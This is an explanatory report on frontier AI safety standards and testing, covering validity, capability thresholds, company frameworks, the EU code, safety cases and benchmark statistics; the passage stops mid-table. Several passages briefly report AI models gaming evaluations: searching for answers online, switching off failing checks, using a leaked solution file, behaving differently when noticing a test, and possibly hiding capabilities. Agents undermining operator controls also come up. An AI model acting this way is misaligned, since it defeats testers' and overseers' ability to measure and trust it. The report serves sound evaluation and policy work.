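# Safety standards and testing for frontier AI: what the evidence can show and how it informs rules

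## What a safety standard for frontier AI is and who tests against it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples. Many of these systems are now agents, which take actions on their own, such as running code or booking a flight, rather than only answering questions. A safety standard for frontier AI is a written, shared set of requirements for such a model or the company developing it. Tests and other evidence help determine whether a developer meets the standard and whether the standard requires the right things.

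Which models count as frontier AI changes as new ones are released, so testers need a rule for choosing them. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the rule that the AI Security Institute, a British government body, used in its first year. The institute picked systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones, judging this partly by the computing power used in training, which tends to rise with capability. It conceded that the rule could miss other systems that pose a risk.

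### Standards, laws, guidelines and company frameworks

A standard is voluntary until a law or contract refers to it. A law binds everyone it covers, and a regulator or court can enforce it. A guideline only makes recommendations. In autumn 2026, for instance, three US agencies issued ten voluntary practices for when an AI agent, during training or testing, acts without instruction in ways that undermine its operator's controls. A developer that ignored all ten would not in itself be breaking any law. According to ExecutiveGov, the recommended steps include watching for unexpected activity, confirming containment before agents resume work, and notifying the government.

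A frontier safety framework can look much like a standard, but a single developer writes it for itself, interprets it and can amend it. The framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what the developer will do if it finds them. Two developers can therefore run quite different tests for the same danger and both truthfully report that they kept to their frameworks. The British government gave this inconsistency as a reason for setting up a public tester. Its *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* acknowledged that developers do their own safety research but found "no common standard in quality or consistency".

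In practice these categories overlap. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, which gives a private document some legal force. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The word "framework" is also used for different kinds of document. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary guidance for organisations of any kind, while a developer's framework sets out one company's promises about its own models.

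### The car crash test, and what frontier AI lacks

Car safety shows how standards and tests fit together when both are mature, a comparison the Associated Press drew in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, crashes cars carrying dummies into walls to measure what a collision does to a human body. Its researchers analyse the data, share it with the public and prescribe national standards. Car safety therefore has an agreed hazard, a fixed test, a public result and a rule that refers to the test.

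The same example helps distinguish three terms that people often confuse when discussing AI. Evaluation is the planned test, in this case the crash. An evaluation of an AI model may test what the model can do, what it tends to do, or whether safeguards can stop it. Validation means checking that the test measures what people use it to judge. If a dummy's neck were far stiffer than a human one, its sensors might give precise readings that didn't help predict injuries. Verification means checking that a claim is true or that a requirement has been met, as when a manufacturer reports that its car passed and an independent tester crashes another car of the same model to check. Verification is of little use without validation, because a car can legitimately pass a test that doesn't measure safety well.

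Before February 2025, the UK institute argued that outside testers could already verify some of what companies claim about frontier AI, but that the science was "too nascent" to certify a system as safe. The methods have developed since, but the conditions that make a crash test work are still mostly missing.

The first difficulty is identifying the hazards. A car has one main use and fairly few ways of hurting people. A general-purpose model can write software, explain chemistry, give medical advice and operate other programs, so testers cannot list every use in advance. The skill that helps a defender find a security flaw also helps an attacker. A single test covers only a small part of even one field. The UK institute found that a model's performance varied greatly between kinds of cyber task, so a low score on one gave no assurance about the rest.

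Developers also replace frontier models within months, and in between they add tools such as web search or let customers train the models further, either of which can change what the models can do. Good testing is slow by comparison. The UK institute estimated that a light automated check would take one to two weeks, including quality assurance and reporting, and that its deepest tier would take several weeks. In that tier, specialists probe the model at length and volunteers may attempt tasks with its help.

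There is also no agreed measure of harm. In a car crash test, a dummy measures forces that correspond to injuries. An equivalent test for a biological attack would itself be dangerous, so testers use proxies, such as questions about laboratory technique, and then have to show that the proxy tracks the danger. Developers must also judge what score is too high, and they have not all chosen the same threshold.

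Lastly, the way a tester handles a model affects the result. Testers have to bring out the model's best performance through better prompts, extra tools or further training, which is called elicitation, and a half-hearted attempt produces a falsely reassuring low score. The test questions may also have appeared in the model's training data, which raises the score. A model may behave differently when the situation looks like a test, and the UK institute worried that somebody might in future manipulate a system into failing chosen tasks to hide what it can do. Cars do not usually behave differently under test, although Volkswagen's diesel engines ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test.

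Hatheway (2026) argued in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that AI has no safeguard equivalent to the clinical trials that drug makers must run under a framework set by the US Food and Drug Administration. She does not dwell on the fact that drug companies run these trials themselves. The results are credible because somebody else decides what counts as a proper trial and reviews the outcome. Testing by AI developers is thus compatible with a serious standard, provided that they do not also write the standard and judge the results.

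### Construct validity and external validity

Two terms describe the most common ways a test misleads. Both appear in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside testers by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that work together on testing methods.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure, and it depends on how people use the test. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, gave the Associated Press an example. Older tests of an agent that books flights check only whether the correct booking exists at the end, so an agent can pass even if it made a huge mistake on the way, such as buying three tickets and cancelling two. The score is a valid measure of whether the agent completes bookings, but not of whether it acts safely.

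External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test. Suppose specialists write precise questions about handling a dangerous microbe and a model answers nearly all of them. The score may measure the model's knowledge well, but a beginner might not get the same help, because beginners ask vague questions, leave out important details and misread the replies. The UK institute therefore recommended that prompts imitate the inexperience of the user the tester is worried about, and suggested taking them from real conversations where possible. A test can also underestimate the risk, when a determined attacker with better tools gets more out of a model than the tester did.

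### Who writes the standards and who tests

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are the first to test their models, which they do before release. They also write their own safety frameworks and, for the most part, decide what outsiders may see.

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests AI for the British government. It grew out of a Frontier AI Taskforce and launched at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety in 2023. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, and in July 2026 the government announced its move from the technology department to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*). It concentrates on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) described it as a template for other countries. Australia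 opened its own AI security centre in 2026.

The American counterpart is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

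The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises compliance with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so unlike the British and American testers, it has a law to enforce. The International Network links the public bodies of its ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It was formed in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It publishes shared advice on methods but does not regulate.

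Formal bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, produce standards in the strict sense, through expert committees that work by consensus. These standards carry weight in contracts and courts, but they take years to write. That pace suits products such as lifts and plugs better than AI models with a lifespan of months.

Finally, there are independent evaluators, mostly small firms and non-profits such as METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. They depend on developers for access, which developers can limit. Whom to trust is also a political question. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in catastrophic risk from AI.

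### "Super Intelligence" in American documents

CAISSI's current name reflects an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, which told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" where they had written "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The full text, which Hindustan Times printed in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the same meaning as the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence. That definition, in the U.S. Code under *Definitions*, covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, so even a simple program for forecasting electricity demand plausibly qualifies.

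Elsewhere, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Some American groups have adopted the new spelling but kept a meaning close to this one. Hammond, in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, reserved it for agents that exceed human experts in several respects, and explicitly excluded spam filters and chess engines. In a federal document, however, "SI" means "AI", and its use does not imply that officials have found a model smarter than people.

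Older documents need not change, so both terms are in use. NIST's long-standing web page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), but it still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework". The official definition may also change, since the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new one for Congress, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

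### From Bletchley to the audit laws

Government testing began in 2023, when Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute around the time of the Bletchley summit. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, and 27 countries and the EU recognised that governments had a role in deciding which risks are unacceptable. The first detailed rules followed in 2025, with the EU's code of practice in July and California's SB 53 in September. In 2026 American states passed laws on independent audits of developers, while the federal government acted mostly through agreements with companies. An executive order that summer provided for government access to powerful new models up to 30 days early, according to GigaLaw's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models*; UK AISI's deepest tier of testing could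 use up most of that time. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In late September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and agreed to work with "independent auditors", as Hindustan Times reported in *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The ten practices for AI incidents came out that autumn.

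### The kinds of evidence

With no single crash to run, regulators and developers have to piece a judgement together from several sources, each suited to a different question.

- Benchmark tests: how well does a model do on a fixed set of tasks, compared with other models or with people?
- Uplift experiments: how much better do people do a task with the model than with the resources they already had?
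- Trials of agents and safeguards: what does a model do once it can act, and how hard is it to get past the measures meant to stop misuse?
- Audits and other independent checks: are the developer's claims true?
- Usage data: what do people and businesses do with a model after its release?
- Incident reports: what has already gone wrong?
- Trends and forecasts: when might models reach a capability that they do not yet have?

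## Writing a standard that can be tested

Evidence can settle whether a developer meets a standard only if the standard specifies which results would count against the developer. Words such as "adequate", "appropriate" and "robust" don't do that. A tester who gave a model a two-hour quiz and one who spent three months testing it in a laboratory could both honestly report that the testing was adequate.

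Getting from a worry to a requirement that testers can apply takes roughly seven decisions:

1. Name the harm.
2. Describe how a model would contribute to it.
3. Choose an observable sign that the model could make that contribution.
4. Set the threshold, meaning the level at which a duty begins.
5. Name the test, including which version of the model the tester uses.
6. State how confident the tester must be in the result.
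7. State what the developer must do if the model crosses the threshold.

### Rewriting "adequate testing for biological risk"

Suppose a draft law requires "adequate testing for biological risk". That could cover a laboratory accident, bad medical advice about an infection, or a terrorist attack. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) defines the risk more narrowly as enabling attacks or accidents, including by making them feasible for people who could not have managed them before. This example uses a still narrower risk, the deliberate release of a known pathogen. Toxins and newly designed organisms would need separate clauses.

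Next, the drafter has to decide how skilled an attacker to assume. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares companies' answers, which differ. Anthropic's policy at the time described people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, described someone with only introductory experience of biology, while Microsoft had separate levels for low-skilled people, medium-skilled people and experts. The companies also measured a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI compared it with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with a baseline that excluded generative AI. A model could therefore cross one company's threshold and stay below another's even if both companies agreed on what it can do.

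The example will use science graduates who have never worked in a laboratory and compare those who have the model with those who have only the internet. This makes the test repeatable, but it leaves out experts, and a model that helps an expert design a new pathogen may be more dangerous than one that helps a novice.

The observable sign has to be performance on proxy tasks, which are ordinary laboratory tasks that use harmless organisms but require similar skills. A fixed list of tasks lets two testers run the same trial. But the list becomes outdated as laboratory equipment improves, and developers can train a model to do well on it.

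The drafter then has to choose numbers. Suppose 20% of the volunteers without the model complete the tasks, and the drafter considers a gain of 15 percentage points too much. That limit is a judgement about how much extra risk is tolerable, not a scientific finding, and writing it down at least lets people argue about it. If the two groups do equally well, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is about 1.96 × √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / n), where n is the number of people in each group. With 20 people in each group, the margin is about 25 points, which is too wide to rule out a gain of 15. Increasing each group to 100 people reduces it to about 11 points, which is narrow enough to rule out that gain.

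The drafter must also decide who bears the doubt. If a developer passes unless the trial proves a dangerous gain, a small and sloppy trial is the easiest way to pass. If the developer fails unless the trial rules one out, it has a reason to run a large and careful trial. The clause might now read:

> Before releasing a model that scores above the agreed mark on a screening test, the developer shall run a randomised trial with the version of the model that has the fewest safeguards. At least 200 science graduates without laboratory experience shall each spend ten working days on five listed tasks with harmless organisms. A randomly chosen half shall have the model and the internet; the other half shall have the internet but no AI model. Assessors who do not know which group a person was in shall record who completes at least four tasks. The developer shall treat the model as over the threshold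 unless the upper bound of the 95% confidence interval for the difference in completion rates is below 15 percentage points. The developer shall not release a model over the threshold until an outside tester confirms that its safeguards meet the safeguards clause.

Two testers could apply this standard and usually reach the same decision. If 25% of the people with the model succeeded, compared with 20% of those without it, the upper end of the interval would be nearly 17 points and the developer would fail. With the same success rates but 200 people in each group, the developer would pass.

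The trial is expensive. It takes 200 volunteers and several weeks, and the developer may replace the model within months, so the clause starts with a cheap screening test. A small company may be unable to afford the trial. A developer with a better method, say one that needs only 30 people, would still have to run the 200-person version. The clause also needs another sentence on training, because a tester who taught the volunteers to use the model well would probably find a larger gain than one who didn't. Even with that sentence, testers will agree on the wrong answer if the laboratory tasks are a poor proxy for the real danger.

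### Five types of requirement

The biological clause sets a capability threshold. Standards can also regulate real-world results, the steps a developer takes, how it organises itself, or what it publishes. Each type requires different evidence, and a developer can formally comply with each in a different way without meeting its purpose.

| Type | Example | Evidence of compliance | Compliance on paper only |
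|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The model contributes to no serious cyberattack | Incident records, investigations, attacks that outsiders report | The developer finds few incidents because it hardly looks |
| Capability threshold | A model above a set level needs stronger safeguards before release | Results from thorough tests, which an outsider can repeat | Half-hearted testing keeps the score below the threshold |
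| Process | The developer tests for a minimum number of days before release | Dated plans, logs and raw outputs | The developer runs the tests and ignores the results |
| Organisational management | A named executive is responsible for risk | Budgets, interviews, and decisions that the executive changed | The executive has the title but no power to delay a release |
| Disclosure | The developer publishes its framework and test results | The publication, checked against internal records | The developer publishes vague or selective text |

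An outcome requirement comes closest to what the public cares about. But for rare and catastrophic harms, a violation shows up only after the harm has occurred, and several years without an incident are weak evidence about an event that might happen once in twenty years. Capability thresholds allow earlier action, but only if the test measures the right thing.

Process and management requirements are easier to check, but also easier to meet in form only. The ten voluntary practices that three US agencies published on 16 October 2026 include a risk assessment before training runs and evaluations. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), developers should start or resume work only when leadership is satisfied with the result. An auditor could verify that the leaders signed a form, but would find it harder to judge whether they had good reason to be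 satisfied, because the practice sets no risk threshold.

### Company thresholds and their consequences

Most developers that publish a frontier safety framework use capability thresholds. METR found them in nine of the twelve frameworks it compared in December 2025. Most describe the thresholds in words, although xAI and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, relied heavily on benchmark scores. Microsoft defended using words instead of numbers, arguing that they allow flexibility while understanding of these risks is still developing.

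OpenAI sets two capability levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before deploying it. A model reaches Critical if it poses a meaningful risk of creating an entirely new route to severe harm. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

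In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply this without a clear result. It announced that it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical for cyberattacks, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra its first model at that level. It limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Doubt alone had therefore been enough to bring in some of the consequences for more than three weeks. The biological clause has the same rule, except that here OpenAI also judged its own doubt.

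When a threshold is defined in words, it can be hard for outsiders to check whether a model has crossed it. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both findings can be true, because a model may help with known weapons and be of little use for new ones. But outsiders can test the second finding only if Anthropic also states what result would have counted as crossing the threshold.

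A developer can also change the consequence attached to a threshold. METR had counted Anthropic among eight companies whose frameworks included conditions for halting development. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone, developers with weaker protections set the pace and the world may become less safe. The objection is that companies are most tempted to cut corners in a close race, so the new condition removes the pledge just when it would matter. Both arguments have force, and together they support putting the consequence in a shared rule,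 because a developer has less to lose by stopping if it knows its rivals must stop too.

### Who has to comply: computing power and revenue

A standard also needs a rule for whom it covers that can be applied before anyone has tested the model. Legislators have mostly based this rule on the computing power used in training. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk", the category with the strictest duties, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. By a common rule of thumb, training compute is six times the number of the model's parameters (its adjustable internal values) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would come to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, and doubling the parameters would put it well over.

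California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and adds a revenue test. Only developers whose annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeds $500 million must publish and follow a frontier framework. The revenue test spares small firms the paperwork, but revenue has no direct connection with danger. A start-up with several billion dollars from investors but little revenue could train a frontier model and be exempt from that duty.

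Both measures are useful because a developer can work them out in advance and an auditor can check them from records. But computing power is only a proxy for capability, as the experts who chaired the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter noted in a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years. They urged the European Commission to update the threshold, give developers a quick way to contest the presumption, and explore triggers that take account of capability.

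### The EU code's Safety and Security chapter

The EU code's Safety and Security chapter is the most detailed attempt so far to spell out how developers should test frontier models under a law. Following the chapter does not conclusively prove that a developer complies with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in 2025 that the chapter might shape what other countries expect of developers.

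A developer that signs must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. For each risk, it must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors such as a test that understates the model's abilities. It may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable, but the European Commission left each company to set its own threshold.

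Appendix 3 of the chapter covers the tests themselves and demands three qualities:

- **Internal validity:** the result is as accurate as possible within the test. A developer can show this with large enough samples, repeated runs, and precautions against test questions leaking into the training data.
- **External validity:** the result holds outside the test, which developers can support by documenting how the test setting differs from real conditions.
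- **Reproducibility:** somebody else who uses the same data, code and conditions gets consistent results.

These qualities can conflict. Publishing the five laboratory tasks in the biological clause would help others reproduce the trial, but later models might learn from the published answers, which would damage internal validity. To avoid this, the code lets developers give the material securely to the EU AI Office. Construct validity, which is whether the test measures the right quality, is not one of the three, although the external validity requirement partly covers it.

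The appendix also requires developers to bring out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and to give the model tools like those it will have in use. The code treats 20 business days as an appropriate testing time for most risks and methods. The report to the AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These can reveal whether a model scored low because it lacked the ability or because it refused to answer.

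Many of the code's terms are still open to interpretation. It defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research and practice, beyond "best practice", so the meaning changes as the field advances. Numerical performance indicators would have fixed the meaning, but the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained none and said not to expect any in the final version. It strengthened the reporting duties instead.

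The code calls for outside testers to have "appropriate" access, and *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access to make that term more specific. Testers at the lowest level can only send the model questions and read its answers, while those at the highest can also inspect its internal workings and train it further. A contract or a regulator could refer to these levels by number. The levels are still a proposal, and the researchers expect the way they correspond to the code's terms to change over time.

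The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight developers reported with the code's requirement for thorough elicitation. It recorded details such as flexible limits on how much text a model could generate during cyber tests. Such a comparison can reveal that a developer reported nothing, but not how hard it tried to elicit a model's capabilities.

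METR (2025) approached the problem from the developer's side, with a template for a framework that would satisfy the code. One line commits the company to maintaining "scientific standards for internal validity, external validity, and reproducibility". The promise is sensible, but a company could copy it into its framework without changing any of its tests, and only the test records would show whether it had met those standards.

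### Safety cases

A standard can require a safety case instead of setting a fixed pass mark. The developer has to make a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and a reviewer then looks for weak points. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms have long used safety cases.

Suppose a developer wants to offer a model with strong hacking skills to security firms. The main claim, that this release is safe enough, might depend on three smaller claims: that the vetting of customers keeps criminals out, that filters block most attacks if a criminal gets in, and that the developer would notice a stolen account within a day. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as an attempt by outsiders to get through the vetting under a false name. If the evidence for one claim fails, the reviewer can see which other claims lose support.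 With a pass mark, a model that scores 14 is acceptable and one that scores 16 is not, regardless of the developer's safeguards.

The EU code comes close to requiring a safety case, although it doesn't use the term. A developer must give the AI Office a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable and list foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This list is especially useful for frontier AI because a new tool or an easy way around a filter can invalidate a justification that was sound at release.

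The weakness of a safety case is that the developer chooses the argument. Reviewers need enough skill and access to challenge it, and two competent reviewers may disagree. Preparing a safety case can also become a formality. After a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, Charles Haddon-Cave found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that those who prepared its safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was already safe. People preparing a safety case for a frontier model could make the same mistake. One remedy is to combine the two approaches by setting a fixed threshold for when a developer must produce a safety case and having reviewers judge the case on its merits.

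### The formal standards bodies

No formal standard yet sets a pass mark for the dangerous capabilities of frontier models. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, so a company can be certified without anyone measuring what its models can do. CEN and CENELEC have been writing standards mainly for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Signatories to the EU code may rely on international standards where these address the same issues as the code.

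Cybersecurity standards are further along. The IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026) reported that the European Telecommunications Standards Institute published EN 304 223 in January 2026, with 13 principles for securing AI systems from design to retirement. The standard covers threats to AI systems, such as tampering with the training data, but does not address what a well-protected model might help its user do. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* noted that the method for assessing conformity was still in development, so the requirements were published before there was an agreed way to test for them.

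NIST's recent documents on frontier systems are voluntary guidance. The agency has also begun to develop ways of testing models. In July 2026, according to ExecutiveGov, it launched a programme that evaluates them on sequestered data. Withholding test data from developers makes the answers less likely to end up in a model's training data.

Britain is working on technical practices first, so that methods can be shown to work before a committee fixes them in a formal standard. On 12 October 2026, UK AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which covers the practices that developers most urgently need and how the institute will develop them with industry. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, described it as guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate models. The UK government took a similar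 approach before the Bletchley summit, when its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) presented developers' safety practices as still emerging. Three years later, some of the most urgent practices have yet to be developed, which could be a reason to keep waiting or a warning that the wait may be long.

### How precise should standards be now?

Supporters of precise standards can point to the confusion without them. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported that safety institutes use different assessments and that OpenAI and Anthropic had objected to the lack of standardisation between the British and American ones. A model's result therefore depends partly on who tested it. Vague rules also favour the least careful developer, which can choose the least demanding reading of "adequate" while a careful competitor spends more to meet a stricter one. And a regulator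 will struggle to enforce a rule if every dispute is about what an adjective means.

The case against precise standards is that nobody yet knows which numbers to specify. A precise test that measures the wrong thing may be worse than a vague one, because a pass looks like proof of safety. Developers would work to pass the fixed test and might neglect dangers it doesn't cover. Formal standards also change slowly, so a threshold that seems cautious today could be irrelevant two models later and still be in force.

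SB 53 is a compromise between the two. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a law that lets companies design their own methods, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check it, so that later rules can be based on more knowledge. California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the companies' frameworks must be. If they can stay general, the state will collect a lot of text that it can't compare.

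The objections apply much more strongly to pass marks than to rules on how developers report their tests. A standard could already require every developer to state which version of the model it tested, how it brought out the model's abilities, how many attempts or volunteers it used, and how large the margin of error was. Developers can report all of this before anyone knows the right threshold, and nobody will be able to work out the threshold without it. The pass marks could be provisional, with a date for review. The chairs of the EU code's safety chapter suggested a review about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Several generations of frontier models can be released and replaced in two years, so emergency updates might be needed more often than the chairs expected.

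## Benchmark tests and the statistics behind a score

The cheap screening test in the biological clause would usually be a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. In an automated benchmark, software marks the answers, often with the help of a second language model, so a tester can put hundreds of questions to dozens of models at little cost.

Two public documents explain how to run such a test. NIST released the first, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST AI 800-2), as a draft in January 2026. The agency called the practices preliminary and invited comments until the end of March. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published the second, a guide for outside testers, in July. It builds on NIST's draft but gives more detailed advice on bringing out a model's abilities. *NIST Seeks Public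 Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST considers automated benchmarks best for structured tasks with checkable answers that stay the same over time. They work less well when the task is subjective, changes quickly or involves a person.

### Deciding what to measure

Suppose the screening test has 200 questions about laboratory work with microbes, and a model that scores above 65% must go through the volunteer trial. The tester should start by writing down what the result is for. Ranking models requires questions of every difficulty, but this tester mainly needs questions near the level at which a model becomes useful to an attacker. A tester who skips this step can easily choose a well-known benchmark whose score doesn't help with the decision.

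After testing whether language models steer home buyers by race, the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights group, came to think that this first step matters most. In the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), NFHA and 17 other organisations argued that even a well-run evaluation can miss the worst harms if nobody set out to find them. They want tests in fields such as housing, lending and employment to check whether a model treats identical requests differently depending on a person's race or sex, and whether its answers leave one group worse off overall. Several of their recommendations would be requirements, which a voluntary guide can't impose. But their main point also applies to dangerous capabilities. For example, a tester who asks a model only about growing microbes won't learn whether it helps people get around the checks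 on buying them.

The next step is to define the construct, the specific ability that the test should measure. "Knowledge of biology" is too broad, but "working out from a written description why a standard laboratory procedure failed" is narrow enough that two people could agree on which questions belong. The International Network also advises testers to measure different skills separately. If half the questions include a photograph, a model that reads images badly will get a low score even if it answers text-only biology questions well.

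The tester then looks for an existing benchmark that fits, and should read some of the questions instead of trusting the title. The benchmark needs the right range of difficulty and ideally a human score for comparison, because nobody can tell whether 65% is alarming without knowing what a trained biologist would score. Automation also tempts testers to measure whatever fits multiple-choice questions, which are the easiest to mark by machine, even though people in a laboratory don't get four options to choose from. A model that knows the answers to 60% of the questions and guesses the rest would score about 70%, and in this example the guesses would take it over the mark.

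### Putting the questions to the model

The protocol covers how the tester words the prompts, which settings the model runs with and how many times it gets each question. Testers should mark every model's answers in the same way, but giving every model identical prompts is not always fair. If a prompt works badly on one model, the result shows little about what that model could do with a better prompt. When screening for dangerous capabilities, testers want to see each model's best performance, so they may need to use different prompts for different models.

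Small differences in settings can change a score a lot. Many models have an adjustable level of reasoning effort, and a higher level usually improves the score and raises the cost. Cloud companies may run the same model in a compressed form or with a shorter memory. The tester also has to record whether the safeguards were on, because the totals don't distinguish a refusal from a wrong answer. Smith reported that NIST considers the choice of whether to allow internet access especially important, because a model with a browser may find the answers online.

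Elicitation can inflate a score because testers try many prompts and keep the one that scores highest, and some of that improvement is luck with those particular questions. The International Network calls tuning and reporting on the same questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests dividing the benchmark into two to five questions for early experiments, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that the tester doesn't look at until the final run.

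With a 200-question benchmark, that split would leave only 40 to 60 questions for the final score, giving a margin of error of about 12 to 14 percentage points. The International Network says that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions usually matters more. For a decision as close as this one, the tester should keep all 200 questions for the final run and use other questions for tuning.

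### Marking the answers

If each question has a single correct answer, a simple program can mark the answers. Longer answers need a person or a "judge" model with detailed marking instructions. Judge models make mistakes, which may not cancel out. If a judge accepts one wrong answer in five, a model that gets 62.5% right will score 70%. NIST's draft and the International Network's guide therefore both rely on people to check the process, and the International Network wants testers to compare a representative sample of the judge's marks with human ones. When NFHA staff read the raw data from their housing test, they found invented facts and broken prompts that automated scoring had missed. NFHA also warned that a company may withdraw the judge model, leaving the tester unable to repeat the evaluation.

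Testers also have to choose how to count repeated attempts. A user who relies on a model cares about its average performance, but an attacker who can recognise a good answer can keep trying. A model that succeeds in 10% of independent attempts will succeed at least once in 20 attempts about 88% of the time. Both figures are accurate, but a rule that doesn't specify which to report leaves the choice to the tester.

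Debugging should begin with a small run and continue throughout the evaluation. Testers read the transcripts, especially of failures and odd results, to see whether the model misunderstood the instructions, refused, or gave a correct answer in the wrong format. They also look for cheating. The International Network lists models that searched for benchmark answers online, switched off the checks they were failing, or found a solution file left in the test environment. A model that behaves differently because it has noticed it is being tested is harder to catch, since its answer may not mention this.

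The tester should record the model version, the settings, the company that ran the model, the number of attempts and the margin of error, and keep complete logs of the model's answers and the judge's marks.

### From a score to a decision

Suppose a model answers 140 of 200 benchmark questions correctly, a score of 70%. If the questions are independent, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from about 63.6% to 76.4%. If testers repeated the test many times with new questions of the same kind, about 95% of their intervals would contain the model's true accuracy.

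The 65% mark lies inside this interval, so the result doesn't settle whether the model's true accuracy is above it. The decision depends on which number the rule uses. The table compares three rules, and its last two columns show how often each would misjudge a model whose true accuracy is five points above or below the mark.

| The developer must run the trial if... | Decision for a score of 70% | Chance that a model with a true accuracy of 70% avoids the trial | Chance that a model with a true accuracy of 60% has to run it |
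|---|---|---|---|
| the lower bound is above 65% | No trial | About 65% | Under 1% |
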